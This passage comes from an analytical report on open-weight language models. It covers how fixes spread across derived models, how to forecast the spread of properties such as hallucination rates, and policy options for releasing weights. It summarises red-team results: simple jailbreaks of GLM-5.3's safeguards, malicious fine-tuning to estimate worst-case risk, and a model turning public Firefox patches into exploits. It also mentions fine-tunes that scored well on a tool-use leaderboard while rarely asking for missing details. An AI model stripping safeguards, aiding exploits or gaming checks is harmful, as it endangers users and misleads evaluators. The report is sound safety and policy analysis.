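A fault in either of the two could have spread to much of the family, and so could an early repair. A late repair would spread much less, because the 146 existing descendants wouldn't change if IBM corrected the original now, and a fix to one branch wouldn't reach the others.

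Users may also struggle to tell which version has the fix. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derived models have documentation with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Derived models also tend to list fewer languages than their parents, usually keeping English. A business with customers in Thailand might reasonably stay with a flawed original if the repaired version had been tested only in English.

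### How long old versions stay in use

Nobody seems to have measured how long people typically keep running a version after a better one appears, and download records aren't enough to work it out. Longpre and colleagues found a disproportionate number of downloads of models from before 2023, but attributed them to outdated software that loads the models automatically without really using them. vLLM's own automated tests, for example, repeatedly download a small Meta model from 2022. The researchers therefore counted only downloads of models less than a year old in their main rankings. That is reasonable for measuring current popularity, but it also excludes any real use of older models.

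Popular models turn over quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that, as of July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. This figure covers only that month's downloads, so it doesn't show which models people had stopped running.

Direct evidence comes from a scan of computers running Ollama, a free program for using models on one's own machine. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study done with the internet-mapping company Censys, found 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries that anyone on the internet could reach. SecurityWeek reports that Llama models were the most common, followed by Qwen2, Gemma2 and Qwen3, in that order. The scan lasted 293 days, according to TechInformed, and SentinelLABS published the results in January 2026. Qwen3 had been out for about nine months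 by then, but the older Qwen2 family was still more common.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Qwen3, which didn't exist when the scan began. The "Qwen2" label probably also includes Qwen2.5, which has a similar design. Servers accidentally left open aren't a random sample, and having a model installed doesn't mean that anyone uses it. Even so, the scan is better evidence of persistence than downloads are, because it detected models on people's machines.

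Some people keep an old version deliberately. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) point out in *The Use of Open Models in Research* that researchers can't replicate results from a closed model once its developer withdraws it, but can keep an open-weight model for as long as they like. A company that has tested its product on one version may also keep that version, preferring known faults to unknown ones.

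The software that runs the model can also stay out of date. Thailand's cybersecurity agency, ThaiCERT, warned in *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) that attackers might be able to steal data from more than 300,000 servers. It is unclear how many were vulnerable, but no central host could update them all.

### What download counts miss

Downloads are a weak sign of use because they can understate or overstate it. A hosting company can download a model once and answer millions of requests with it, while an automated test can download a model every day without doing any useful work with it. Longpre and colleagues reduce the overcounting by counting at most one download per user per day, but they can't see what happens on a host's servers or after someone copies a file from another site.

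Their data also include only models that were still public at the time of collection, so they exclude any that Hugging Face or the uploader had taken down, even if copies still circulate. The researchers considered using traffic from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, but judged its users and models too unrepresentative. They recommend treating download figures as evidence of broad trends rather than precise market shares.

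### Errors across all use

The effect of a repair depends on how many errors it prevents and how much of the total use it reaches. In a toy example with invented numbers, people send a model a million requests a month and 5% of the answers contain an error, which makes 50,000 errors. Someone publishes a repaired version that removes 80% of errors, so its error rate is 1%. It attracts 10% of the requests:

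- The repaired version answers 100,000 requests and makes 1,000 errors.
- The original answers 900,000 requests and makes 45,000 errors.

The total is 46,000, a fall of 8%. If a repair removes a share *r* of errors where it is applied and reaches a share *u* of use, total errors fall by *r* × *u*, here 0.8 × 0.1. On a benchmark, this repair would look like a near-complete success. But a template correction that removes only 20% of errors would cut the total by more, 10%, if it reached hosts with half of all use.

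The formula assumes that the people who switch would otherwise have had as many errors as everyone else. But careful users may switch first, and they may already have had fewer errors. If the people who switch originally had half the error rate of other users, the repair would cut total errors by only about 4%. If they had twice the rate, perhaps because errors led them to switch, the cut would be about 15%.

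Share of use also has to be measured in requests, which download counts don't show. A fine-tune with 10% of a model's downloads might handle almost none of the requests if most people use the original through a few large hosts, or most of them if one of those hosts adopts it.

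## How can the spread of a safety-relevant property be forecast?

When forecasting how fast a property will spread among open-weight models, it helps to first establish whether it is a dangerous capability or a protection. Anyone can get a dangerous capability once a single developer publishes a model that has it, whereas a protection helps only where somebody builds, ships and uses it. The usual four-month capability lag predicted almost exactly when the first open-weight family would cut its hallucination rate to 40%, but it predicted poorly when the other families would follow. DeepSeek's models were still far above that level eight months after the test came out.

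### Capabilities and protections

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed about every nine months. At those rates, the cost halves every six and a half months and falls about 160-fold in four years, close to the actual drop of at least 200-fold.

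Cheaper training has two effects, which *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) described for training with less data. More groups can reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each group can get better performance from its existing budget (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore stay ahead and usually find new dangerous capabilities first, but other groups reach them later.

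Developers face no such pressure to add protections. As training gets cheaper, so does teaching a model to resist jailbreaks, but a developer who isn't interested still won't do it.

Capabilities and protections also need different calculations. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of releasing an open-weight model with some property in the next six months. The chance that at least one does is 65%. If the property is skill at designing pathogens, the 65% figure matters, because anyone can download that one model. If it is resistance to jailbreaks, a user of any one developer's models has only a 10% chance of being offered it. Users also have to switch to the new version, which many do slowly or not at all.

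Many properties are somewhere in between. Companies pay for accurate tool calls, so developers improve them without any special concern for safety.

### How soon does a dangerous capability become cheap?

Epoch AI estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If a dangerous capability first appears in a model that cost $100 million to train, this effect alone would bring it within reach of a group with $1 million after about 31 months. But the group wouldn't have to train anything if someone published the weights of a comparable model, which could happen in four to seven months if recent lags hold. Pilz and colleagues also discuss this shortcut. The dates of open releases therefore matter much more for forecasting misuse than the falling cost of training.

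The spread then depends partly on the cost of running a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3 in October 2026 to turn fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If the same trend applies to hacking, which nobody has shown, such an attack would cost about $100 to $200 by October 2027.

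Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card match the best models of any kind from less than a year earlier. A copy of the original analysis on Longterm Wiki puts the delay at 6 to 12 months for a card costing under $2,500. The delay in real use may be somewhat longer, according to the analysis, because developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks.

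Pilz and colleagues argue that protective measures depend on the time between a leading developer discovering a harmful capability and malicious users getting it. Subtracting the time defenders need from this lag gives a rough forecast of how much time they have to spare. If open-weight models are six months behind in hacking, testers take two months to find and report a new skill, and hospitals take three months to update their systems, defenders have one month to spare. Overestimating the lag by two months would remove that margin. In the Firefox case there was no time to spare, because developers had published the fixes but users hadn't yet received them.

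### Five questions that should predict speed

Costs say little about protections, so a forecaster needs another way to compare properties. Five questions seem likely to matter:

1. Does the property live in the weights? If it does, everyone who downloads the model gets it. If it depends on a filter or a server setting, every host has to add it.
2. Can software check it? Automatic checks make training easier and give developers a score to compete on.
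3. Is training data available?
4. Do users want it?
5. Can someone easily reverse it? A later release or a careless fine-tune can remove a fragile property even after it has spread.

These questions are a rule of thumb, and five properties are too few to estimate how much each question matters. The answers below rely on evidence from earlier sections.

| Property | In the weights? | Can software check it? | Is there training data? | Do users want it? | Easily reversed? | Predicted spread | What happened |
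|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call accuracy | mostly | yes | yes | yes | no | fast | fits: three months to match the best closed model |
| Abstention | yes | yes | yes | some do | yes | moderate | partly contradicts: very fast in some families, absent in another |
| Factual knowledge | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | fast | contradicts: a lag of at least eight months |
| Jailbreak resistance | partly | known attacks only | known attacks only | some do | yes | slow | mostly fits, but hardened small models appeared within 7 to 12 weeks |
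| Cyber capability | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | fast | fits: a lag of about four to seven months |

The scheme fails most clearly on factual knowledge. All five answers point to fast spread, but knowledge depends heavily on a model's size, and the expense of large models slows the spread of knowledge. A sixth question about cost would correct the prediction. However, adding it after seeing the result would make the scheme fit the past better without showing that it can predict anything.

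Tool-call accuracy also fits less well than it seems to. The leaderboard's software checked whether the agent reached the right final state, and that ability spread. The habit of asking for missing details, which the software didn't check, seems to have weakened in the tuned models. A more careful version of the second question would be "What exactly does the automatic check measure?"

This exercise was done in hindsight, and it is easy to give answers that fit a known result. A fair test would be to fill in the first seven columns for a new property, such as getting a customer's consent before changing a booking, and complete the last column a year later.

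### A worked forecast for hallucination

A forecast needs a question that people can settle later without arguing. For example:

*An open-weight family's newest main model has a hallucination rate above 40% on AA-Omniscience on 5 December 2026. Will its developer release an open-weight model with a rate of 40% or less by 5 June 2027?*

The forecast also needs rules for edge cases. The weights must be available to download by the deadline, and the rate must come from version 1.1 of Artificial Analysis' own test. The model must also answer at least 20% of the questions correctly, which excludes models that decline nearly every question.

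The obvious evidence is what happened after Jackson and colleagues launched the original test on 16 November 2025. Mr Branding (2025), a marketing blog, listed models' rates two weeks later. Its figures match Artificial Analysis' own for Kimi K2 Thinking, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Grok 4, so they are probably good enough for starting values. Four families have enough later results to follow:

| Family | Starting model and rate | First model at 40% or less | Months after launch |
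|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | GLM-4.6, 93% | GLM-5, 11 February 2026 | 2.9 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2, 89% | MiniMax-M2.7, 18 March 2026 | 4.0 |
| Kimi | Kimi K2 Thinking, 74% | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, 81% | none by 31 July 2026 | more than 8.4 |

MiniMax-M2.7 had a rate of 34%, and Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed its improvement over M2.5 entirely to declining more often when it lacked the knowledge to answer. By contrast, in April Artificial Analysis (2026) reported rates of 94% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and 96% for V4 Flash, both higher than their predecessor's.

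According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a July update to V4 Flash raised its Omniscience Index by 7 points to −16, entirely because the model hallucinated less. The April figures imply an accuracy of about 37%. If accuracy didn't change, the new hallucination rate was about 85%, so DeepSeek was still far from crossing the threshold.

DeepSeek's crossing time is censored, since all we know is that it exceeds 8.4 months. The Kaplan-Meier method is a standard way to use such observations. At each crossing, it takes the families that haven't yet crossed and are still under observation, and works out what share of them remain above the threshold. It then multiplies these shares together:

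$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here *S(t)* is the estimated share of families still above 40% after *t* months, *n* is the number still at risk just before a crossing, and *d* is the number that cross at that time. The calculation for these families has three steps:

- At 2.9 months, one of four families crosses, so 3/4 remain.
- At 4.0 months, one of three crosses, and 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 remain.
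- At 5.1 months, one of two crosses, and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 remain.

The median crossing time is therefore 4.0 months, and an estimated 75% of families cross within six months. The curve stays at 1/4 until it ends at 8.4 months, after which no family is under observation.

Four other families on the December list also started high: Qwen and gpt-oss at 90%, Llama 4 at 88% and Nvidia's Llama Nemotron at 76%. A forecaster with no later rates for them would treat them as censored in December 2025. They would then drop out of the calculation before the first crossing, leaving the estimate at 75%. That estimate is right only if they went on to behave like the other four. The true share was 38% (3 of 8) if none of them crossed within six months, and 88% (7 of 8) if all of them did. Finding the missing rates would improve this forecast much more than using a better formula.

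### Why 75% is too confident

Three of the four families crossed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the crossing rate. Even this interval is too narrow, because it assumes the families are independent. Developers read each other's papers and compete on the same leaderboards, so a single change in incentives could have caused all three crossings.

Reversals are another problem, since the Kaplan-Meier method counts a family as finished once it crosses the threshold. By the end of July, three of the four families had reached 40% or less at some point, but Kimi K3 was back up at 51%. Only two families' newest main models, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3, were still at 40% or less. GLM-5.2 was at 28.1% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). MiniMax-M3 reached 16.1% by attempting only 30.9% of questions, and its accuracy was 15.0% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If a model must also answer at least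 20% of questions correctly, only GLM-5.2 qualified. The share of families that qualify is therefore 75% if they only need to have crossed the threshold once, 50% if their newest main model must still be below it, and 25% if that model must also meet the accuracy requirement.

A model family's hallucination rate can also rise and fall before it crosses the threshold. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that MiniMax's index fell from −30 for M2.1 to −41 for M2.5 while accuracy rose from 22% to 25%, which implies that the hallucination rate rose from about 67% to 88%. Five weeks later, the rate for M2.7 was 34%, so a forecast that extrapolated MiniMax's trend in February would have been badly wrong. Llama's rate also rose, from 51% for Llama 3.1 405B to 88% for the newer Llama 4 Maverick.

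The six-month estimate also depends on the threshold. Kimi K2.6 only just crossed it, with a rate of 39%. If the threshold had been 35%, the model would have failed and the estimate would have been 50%.

The 75% estimate may also not fit the period being forecast. It describes families in the first months after the test came out, whereas a family still above 40% in December 2026 has had over a year to improve. A simple alternative is to assume that a family is equally likely to cross in any month. There were three crossings in 20.4 months of combined observation across the four families, or about 0.15 a month, which gives a 59% chance of crossing in six months, with an interval from 17% to 92%. Developers that haven't acted after a year of public scores probably care less about this test than those that did, and some may not release a new model before June. A forecast of 40% to 50% seems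 more reasonable than 75%.

### What the four-month lag would have predicted

Claude 4.5 Haiku was the only model on the December 2025 list with a rate below 40%. Epoch AI dates its release to 15 October 2025, so with a four-month lag, the first open-weight model would match it around 15 February 2026. GLM-5 came out on 11 February.

This result is impressive, but one success could easily be luck. The lag Epoch measures for general capability has varied a lot over time, and open-weight models were about seven months behind on its September 2026 test of furniture assembly.

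However, the lag describes only the first open-weight model to reach a score. A forecast that all four families would cross by mid-February would have been wrong about three of them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measured the lag of every record-setting open-weight model on Artificial Analysis' general index. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the smallest lag, at 2.2 months behind a closed model with the same score, but its hallucination rate was 94%. General capability is therefore a poor predictor of when a given family will learn to decline questions.

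A forecaster could sensibly use the lag to predict when the first open-weight model will reach a threshold, and survival estimates to predict how many model families will follow. The date of the first model matters more than the number of later families when the property is a dangerous capability. If the property is a protection, that date is mainly useful for knowing when users could switch to a safer family.

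### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most public forecasts about open-weight models concern capability, and few include probabilities. Dborin's forecast, which extrapolated the lag on one index to zero by December 2026, clearly failed. In June, yaroslavvb found that the lag among recent models had settled at around 2 to 3.5 months. This was a description, not a forecast, but predicting that the lag would stay in that range would have worked well. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were about 3.1 and 2.1 months behind on later versions of the same company's index.

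Epoch AI's August 2025 estimate for consumer hardware, a delay of 6 to 12 months, has also held up in at least one case. In February 2026, Alibaba released a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good graphics card at reduced precision. Epoch AI gives the hosted version a capability score of 144.9, which OpenAI's o3 had passed about ten months earlier. However, the uncertainty in the Qwen score, from 141 to 151, means the delay could be much shorter or somewhat longer.

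Other forecasts give an order of events without dates. The blogger solresol expects AI capabilities to appear first in specialist systems, then in leading general models, open-weight models, cheap or free models, home graphics cards and finally ordinary office computers. The blogger admits to being a terrible forecaster whose predictions have consistently been too conservative. The order is plausible for capabilities, but a protection such as a classifier that runs outside the model can be lost at any stage.

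No prediction market seems to have tested forecasts about protections such as abstention or jailbreak resistance, so we don't know how well people can predict these properties. Success at forecasting capability lags is weak evidence that they can.

### Changed tests, selective reporting and developers' choices

A forecast can fail because the test changes while the models stay the same. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that models now reach top scores within months on tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years. Test makers respond by revising the tests. Artificial Analysis's version history lists nine versions of its general index in 2026 and three different grading models for AA-Omniscience since its launch.

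The question should therefore name the version and state what happens if nobody runs that version any more. It also helps to compare the results of models tested on both versions. Claude Fable 5.1's scores imply a hallucination rate of about 73% on the original AA-Omniscience and 69% on version 1.1. This suggests that a 40% threshold is about equally hard to meet on both, but one model isn't enough to be sure.

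Applying a new test to old models causes a different error. When yaroslavvb used the 2026 version of the general index to rank models from early 2024, Solar Mini, a small model, ranked above several stronger models of its time. All of those models score close to zero on the hard tests that make up the index, so their order is mostly noise. yaroslavvb removed Solar Mini by hand. A more general solution is to ignore scores near the bottom of the scale, or to use the scores evaluators published when the models were new.

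Selective reporting can bias the choice of data. A developer is more likely to advertise a hallucination rate that has fallen than one that has risen, so a forecaster who collects rates from announcements will find too many improvements. Independent evaluators are a better source. Artificial Analysis reported DeepSeek's very high rates, but its summary of MiniMax-M2.5 gave the index and accuracy without the rate, so a reader has to calculate it to see how far it had risen. The best protection is to list the families before looking at any results and then look up every main release from each. Where a rate is still missing, it is better to report the range of possible answers, such as the 38% to 88% above, than to leave the family out.

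Developers' choices are the hardest source of forecasting error to deal with. Z.ai cut its hallucination rate by 56 points in one release, while DeepSeek let its rate rise in the same spring. Forecasters can at least look at the incentives. Hallucination rate currently makes up 5% of Artificial Analysis' general index, so lowering V4 Pro's rate from 94% to 30% would add 3.2 points to its score. If the extra caution lowered accuracy by 3 points, the score would lose only 0.3 points. That is a decent gain from a change other developers have made within a single release, but DeepSeek may prefer to work on coding, which counts for 25% of the index.

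Statements from developers can be more informative than past scores. If a developer publishes a method for training abstention or promises to reduce hallucination, the forecast probability of improvement should rise before any new model appears. Some decisions will still be surprising, such as Moonshot's choice to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, when the trend in earlier hacking scores would have suggested an increase. Because so few developers make the important decisions, even a well-supported forecast about a single model family should rarely go above 90% or below 10%.

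## What does the evidence imply for decisions about releasing weights?

When a model's main faults are ordinary mistakes, the evidence favours releasing the weights early, with a test that lets hosts check their setup. When a model has a dangerous ability that no earlier open-weight model had, the evidence favours waiting, because outsiders can't fix deliberate misuse and nobody can take the weights back. Developers can best tell these cases apart by fine-tuning the model for harm before release and measuring what it can then do, but few have published such a test. Laws in Europe, California and New York put most duties on the original developer and few on the people who fine-tune the model later.

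### "Release now, and the community will fix it"

This argument has four premises: outsiders can repair the fault, someone will do so soon, the repair will improve behaviour and not just a test score, and it will reach the people whose use matters. The table shows how three of them apply to the weaknesses covered so far.

| Weakness | Can outsiders repair it? | How fast have they done so? | Whom does the repair reach? |
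|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty serving | yes | within weeks, for popular models | all of a host's customers |
| Inaccurate tool calls | yes | about three months | people who choose the fine-tune |
| Guessing when unsure | yes, in experiments | unknown | people who choose the fine-tune |
| Missing knowledge | hardly | no clear case | nobody so far |
| Harmful answers to honest users | partly | 7 to 12 weeks | people who choose the fine-tune |
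| Help with deliberate misuse | no, because the original stays available | not applicable | not the people who intend harm |

A developer who counts on the community to repair a model also assumes that the repairs really improve its behaviour, which is easy to overlook. The xLAM-2 models topped a tool-use leaderboard even though they rarely asked for missing details, and human attackers broke a hardened Llama 3 that had withstood automated attacks. The developer should therefore ask who will make the repairs and who will check them.

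The argument was also stronger in 2024 than it is now, because developers have since made most of the easy improvements themselves, and the remaining faults tend to be harder to fix.

### "Hold back until it is reliable"

The opposite argument, for delaying release, assumes that the model will improve during the delay, that the developer can tell when it is ready, and that nobody else will release something similar in the meantime.

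The first assumption is reasonable for tool use and hallucination if the developer works on them. Z.ai and Moonshot cut their hallucination rates within months, but DeepSeek let its rate rise. But many serving faults appear only when outside hosts run the model, so they can remain after a long delay if no host has access during it.

The second assumption fails if "reliable" means impossible to jailbreak. The UK's AISI eventually jailbroke every model it tested, so a developer with that standard would never release anything. A workable rule has to specify how resistant a model must be and how to test it.

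The third is weakest in the cases where delay would be most valuable. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If a developer waits six months and a rival publishes an equally capable open-weight model after two, the delay provides only two months of protection.

Waiting also has costs:

- **Research.** Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the best of its time.
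- **Privacy.** In a 2024 report, NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, listed confidentiality among the benefits of open weights, because people can use a model without sharing data with another company. Until the weights are out, a hospital that can't send patient records elsewhere has to use an older model or go without.
- **Competition.** NTIA also argued that open weights take some control of the market away from a few large developers.
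- **Repair.** Outsiders can't begin fine-tuning until they have the weights. Suppose they would need three months to fix a fault, and the developer working alone would need six. Holding back then keeps users waiting six months for a model they could have had in three, though it also spares early users the faulty version.

A developer can release a model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are released, which is a reason to wait. Waiting is most useful when relevant information is about to arrive, so a two-week delay for a test result may be more useful than a six-month delay with no plan to learn anything.

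### The July 2026 open letter and its critics

The most prominent recent case for open weights is Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, had signed it at its launch on 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number at 235 by 2 August and interpreted the letter as a response to possible US limits on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google also signed, but Anthropic is not on the August list.

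The signatories argue that open weights let small companies and universities build on advanced models without training their own. They expect more competition among model developers, cloud companies and chipmakers, and they want customers to be able to control their own data and avoid depending on one supplier. On safety, they argue that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They say open models let many people look for weaknesses and build safeguards, and give defenders tools comparable to attackers' tools.

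They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They ask policymakers to provide computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* sets out the main objections to releasing weights. Malicious users can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer can't patch new jailbreaks in copies that people already have. The newsletter also argues that attackers generally have the advantage. For example, if someone released a deadly pathogen, AI might speed up work on a vaccine, but many people would die before it was ready.

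The blogger thezvi is harsher in *Hearing The Fire Alarm*, arguing that the letter's safety claims come from open-source software, where many people read the code, and that most of them don't apply to weights. He also thinks the signatures mean little because the companies gave up nothing by signing, and many of them profit when models become cheap.

The comparison with software holds for some faults. Engineers found the errors in Kimi K2's template and parser by reading code, and fixed them like any other bug. But nobody can find an unwanted behavior by reading billions of weights, and retraining to remove it may introduce another. The letter is therefore more convincing about inspection than about repair. Outsiders have learned a great deal by testing open models with and without filters, stripping their safeguards and comparing hosts, most of which they couldn't do with a closed model.

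Both sides have commercial interests, which is a reason for caution about their views. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. Anthropic, whose researchers have criticised the release of GLM-5.3, sells access to closed models.

### Offering a service before the weights

A developer can offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights later, which is a middle option between immediate release and indefinite delay. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3 and again with K3.1 Pro. It made K3.1 Pro available on 23 October 2026 and promised in Kimi's launch post to publish the weights by 4 November, 12 days later. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed their release on 5 November.

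Z.ai took a similar approach. It planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to finish safety evaluations and security hardening, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). It also tried out the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash in public as "Ox Alpha". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model became popular on OpenRouter and other platforms before Z.ai identified it and released the weights.

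A service period could help with almost any fault that appears in use, because the developer can still change the weights before anyone downloads them. Casper and colleagues recommend staged deployment for this reason, but list it among the field's open technical problems. Hosts can also use the time to get their templates and parsers right.

The evidence that developers can make a model safer before releasing its weights is mixed. Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before release but, as Maier points out, nobody outside the company could check its benchmark results until the weights were out. GLM-5.3's safeguards were still weak after release. Fasano and colleagues, at Anthropic, bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques, none of which worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. Researchers at Epoch AI, which doesn't sell a competing model,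 later tested using GLM-5.3 to attack web browsers. No host, including Z.ai, refused or blocked their requests, although the researchers had described the work as a security exercise.

Two weeks is also too short for any of the safety fine-tunes described earlier, though it is long enough for the fastest serving repairs. Outside evaluators may not even use the time. Clark reported in *Import AI 465* that AISI planned to run its comparison of open and closed models on Kimi K3 only after the weights were public.

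A service period would be more useful if evaluators got access to the model without the company's filters, since people will download the model without them. The developer would also have to be willing to postpone the release if the results were bad, which is harder if it has already announced a date.

### Making the model dangerous before release

Safeguards can disappear within a day of release, so a developer needs to know what its model can do without them. OpenAI tried to find out before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning. They didn't just remove refusals, but tried to make the model as capable as possible in two dangerous fields:

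- For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser.
- For hacking, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent has to break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

They then compared these versions with other open and closed models on tests of severe risk. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability in both fields. Its safety policy requires stronger safeguards for models that reach that level. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what was possible in biology, but didn't substantially advance it. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

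Although this method doesn't close any gap, it is useful because it assesses a model's capability instead of its safeguards, which won't last. If the most dangerous version of a model that a skilled team can make is no more dangerous than models already available, weak safeguards matter much less.

The result depends on who does the fine-tuning and when. OpenAI's team measured what it could achieve with 2025 methods, but anyone can apply better methods to the same weights years later, so the true worst case may exceed the estimate. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although it published its method so others can repeat the work.

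Another problem with comparing a new release to existing open-weight models is that small increases in risk can compound if every developer relies on this comparison. Suppose each new release gives a malicious user 5% more help than the best open-weight model before it. Each increase looks marginal, but after ten releases the help has grown by 63% (1.05^10). A fixed limit prevents this, so OpenAI was sensible to use one alongside the comparison.

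Smaller developers may lack the staff or computing power for such tests, which is a reason for governments or a shared laboratory to run them.

### Tiered release

Under tiered release, a model's openness depends on its risk. For example, a developer might publish a model straight away if it adds nothing dangerous to what is already available, give a riskier one only to vetted researchers, and offer the most dangerous only through its own service. Özcan and colleagues argue for such a system, based on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. In their Transformer article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they add that the decision should depend on current conditions as well as on the model, since a model that is too dangerous today may become acceptable once defences improve.

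The strongest argument for tiered rules is that open-weight models vary greatly in size. Among the ten most downloaded text-generation models in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. A single rule would be too strict for the smallest or too lax for the largest.

Tiered release is the option most directly aimed at misuse, but there is little evidence of how well it works. Licences enforce tiers poorly because they don't physically stop anyone from breaking them. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence. Without common standards, each developer sets its own tiers and can ignore them. When Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025, it published no assessment of them against its own safety framework.

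Restricting access permanently seems easier for companies that never intended to release the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting security flaws, while Z.ai's restrictions on GLM-5.3 were temporary.

### Serving tests and paid maintenance

Tests that compare a host with the developer's own service, such as Moonshot's for Kimi K2, are the best-supported option here because they have already helped engineers restore missing tool calls without retraining the model. A developer that publishes such a test on release day could keep some faults from reaching customers if hosts run it and customers can see the results. The test doesn't prevent misuse or fix faults in the weights.

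Funded maintenance would mean paying someone to keep repairing a model after release, much as software companies support old versions of their programs. It could help people who can't easily switch to a newer model. The maintainer could correct overconfident answers, restore refusals that fine-tuning had weakened, and retest the model when its serving software changed.

Direct evidence that this works is hard to find. Indirect evidence suggests that fixes may take little effort to make, since some safety fine-tunes used only about 1,000 examples. The evidence is less encouraging about whether people would adopt them, so a maintainer would need to work with the large hosts and the groups that convert models for home computers. The shared datasets and evaluation tools proposed in the open letter would make maintenance easier, but someone would still have to do it.

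A maintainer could also score the same model on the same tests every month, which would supply the missing record of how hallucination rates change after release.

### Do defenders get enough time to prepare?

Defenders who get early access to a closed model can find and fix weaknesses before open-weight models catch up. This is a reason both to restrict access to new closed models and to delay the release of comparable open ones.

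The clearest test so far began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 was released about five months later.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to both better models and improvements in how its engineers directed them and filtered their results, and gives the two equal weight.

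The effect seems to have spread beyond one company. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws that major organisations published in June, more than three times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic announced the model. Developers can fix flaws they know about, so most of this increase is probably good news.

However, a fix protects people only when it reaches their computers. In the Firefox test mentioned earlier, GLM-5.3 exploited flaws whose fixes hadn't yet reached users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model succeeded against every Firefox version released between 17 September and 26 October, while similar attempts on Google Chrome failed. Preparing the test cost far more than the attacks themselves, over $100,000 in total.

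Firefox had gained a great deal from early access, and without it attackers might have found many of the same bugs first. But Firefox was still vulnerable, which shows that months of preparation help defenders find flaws without necessarily helping them deliver fixes faster.

Delivering security fixes to users used to be less urgent. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. In June 2026, the company reported that Mythos Preview had built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes, so a closed model could do this before an open one could. The tests of the closed and open models are too different for their dates to give a precise lag.

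Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them sooner. Both browsers now update weekly, which may still be too slow. The researchers don't say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall, and their result doesn't settle the question.

The finding suggests that a short delay gives defenders little extra time to prepare. Z.ai's two-week delay added roughly a tenth to their head start of about five months. A longer delay would help hospitals and other organisations that are slow to update their systems, but only if other developers waited too. In biology, defenders may need much longer than the usual lag between closed and open models, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far more time than updating a browser. The case for holding back weights is therefore stronger for a model with new biological capabilities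 than for one with similar advances in hacking.

### Who is responsible under the law?

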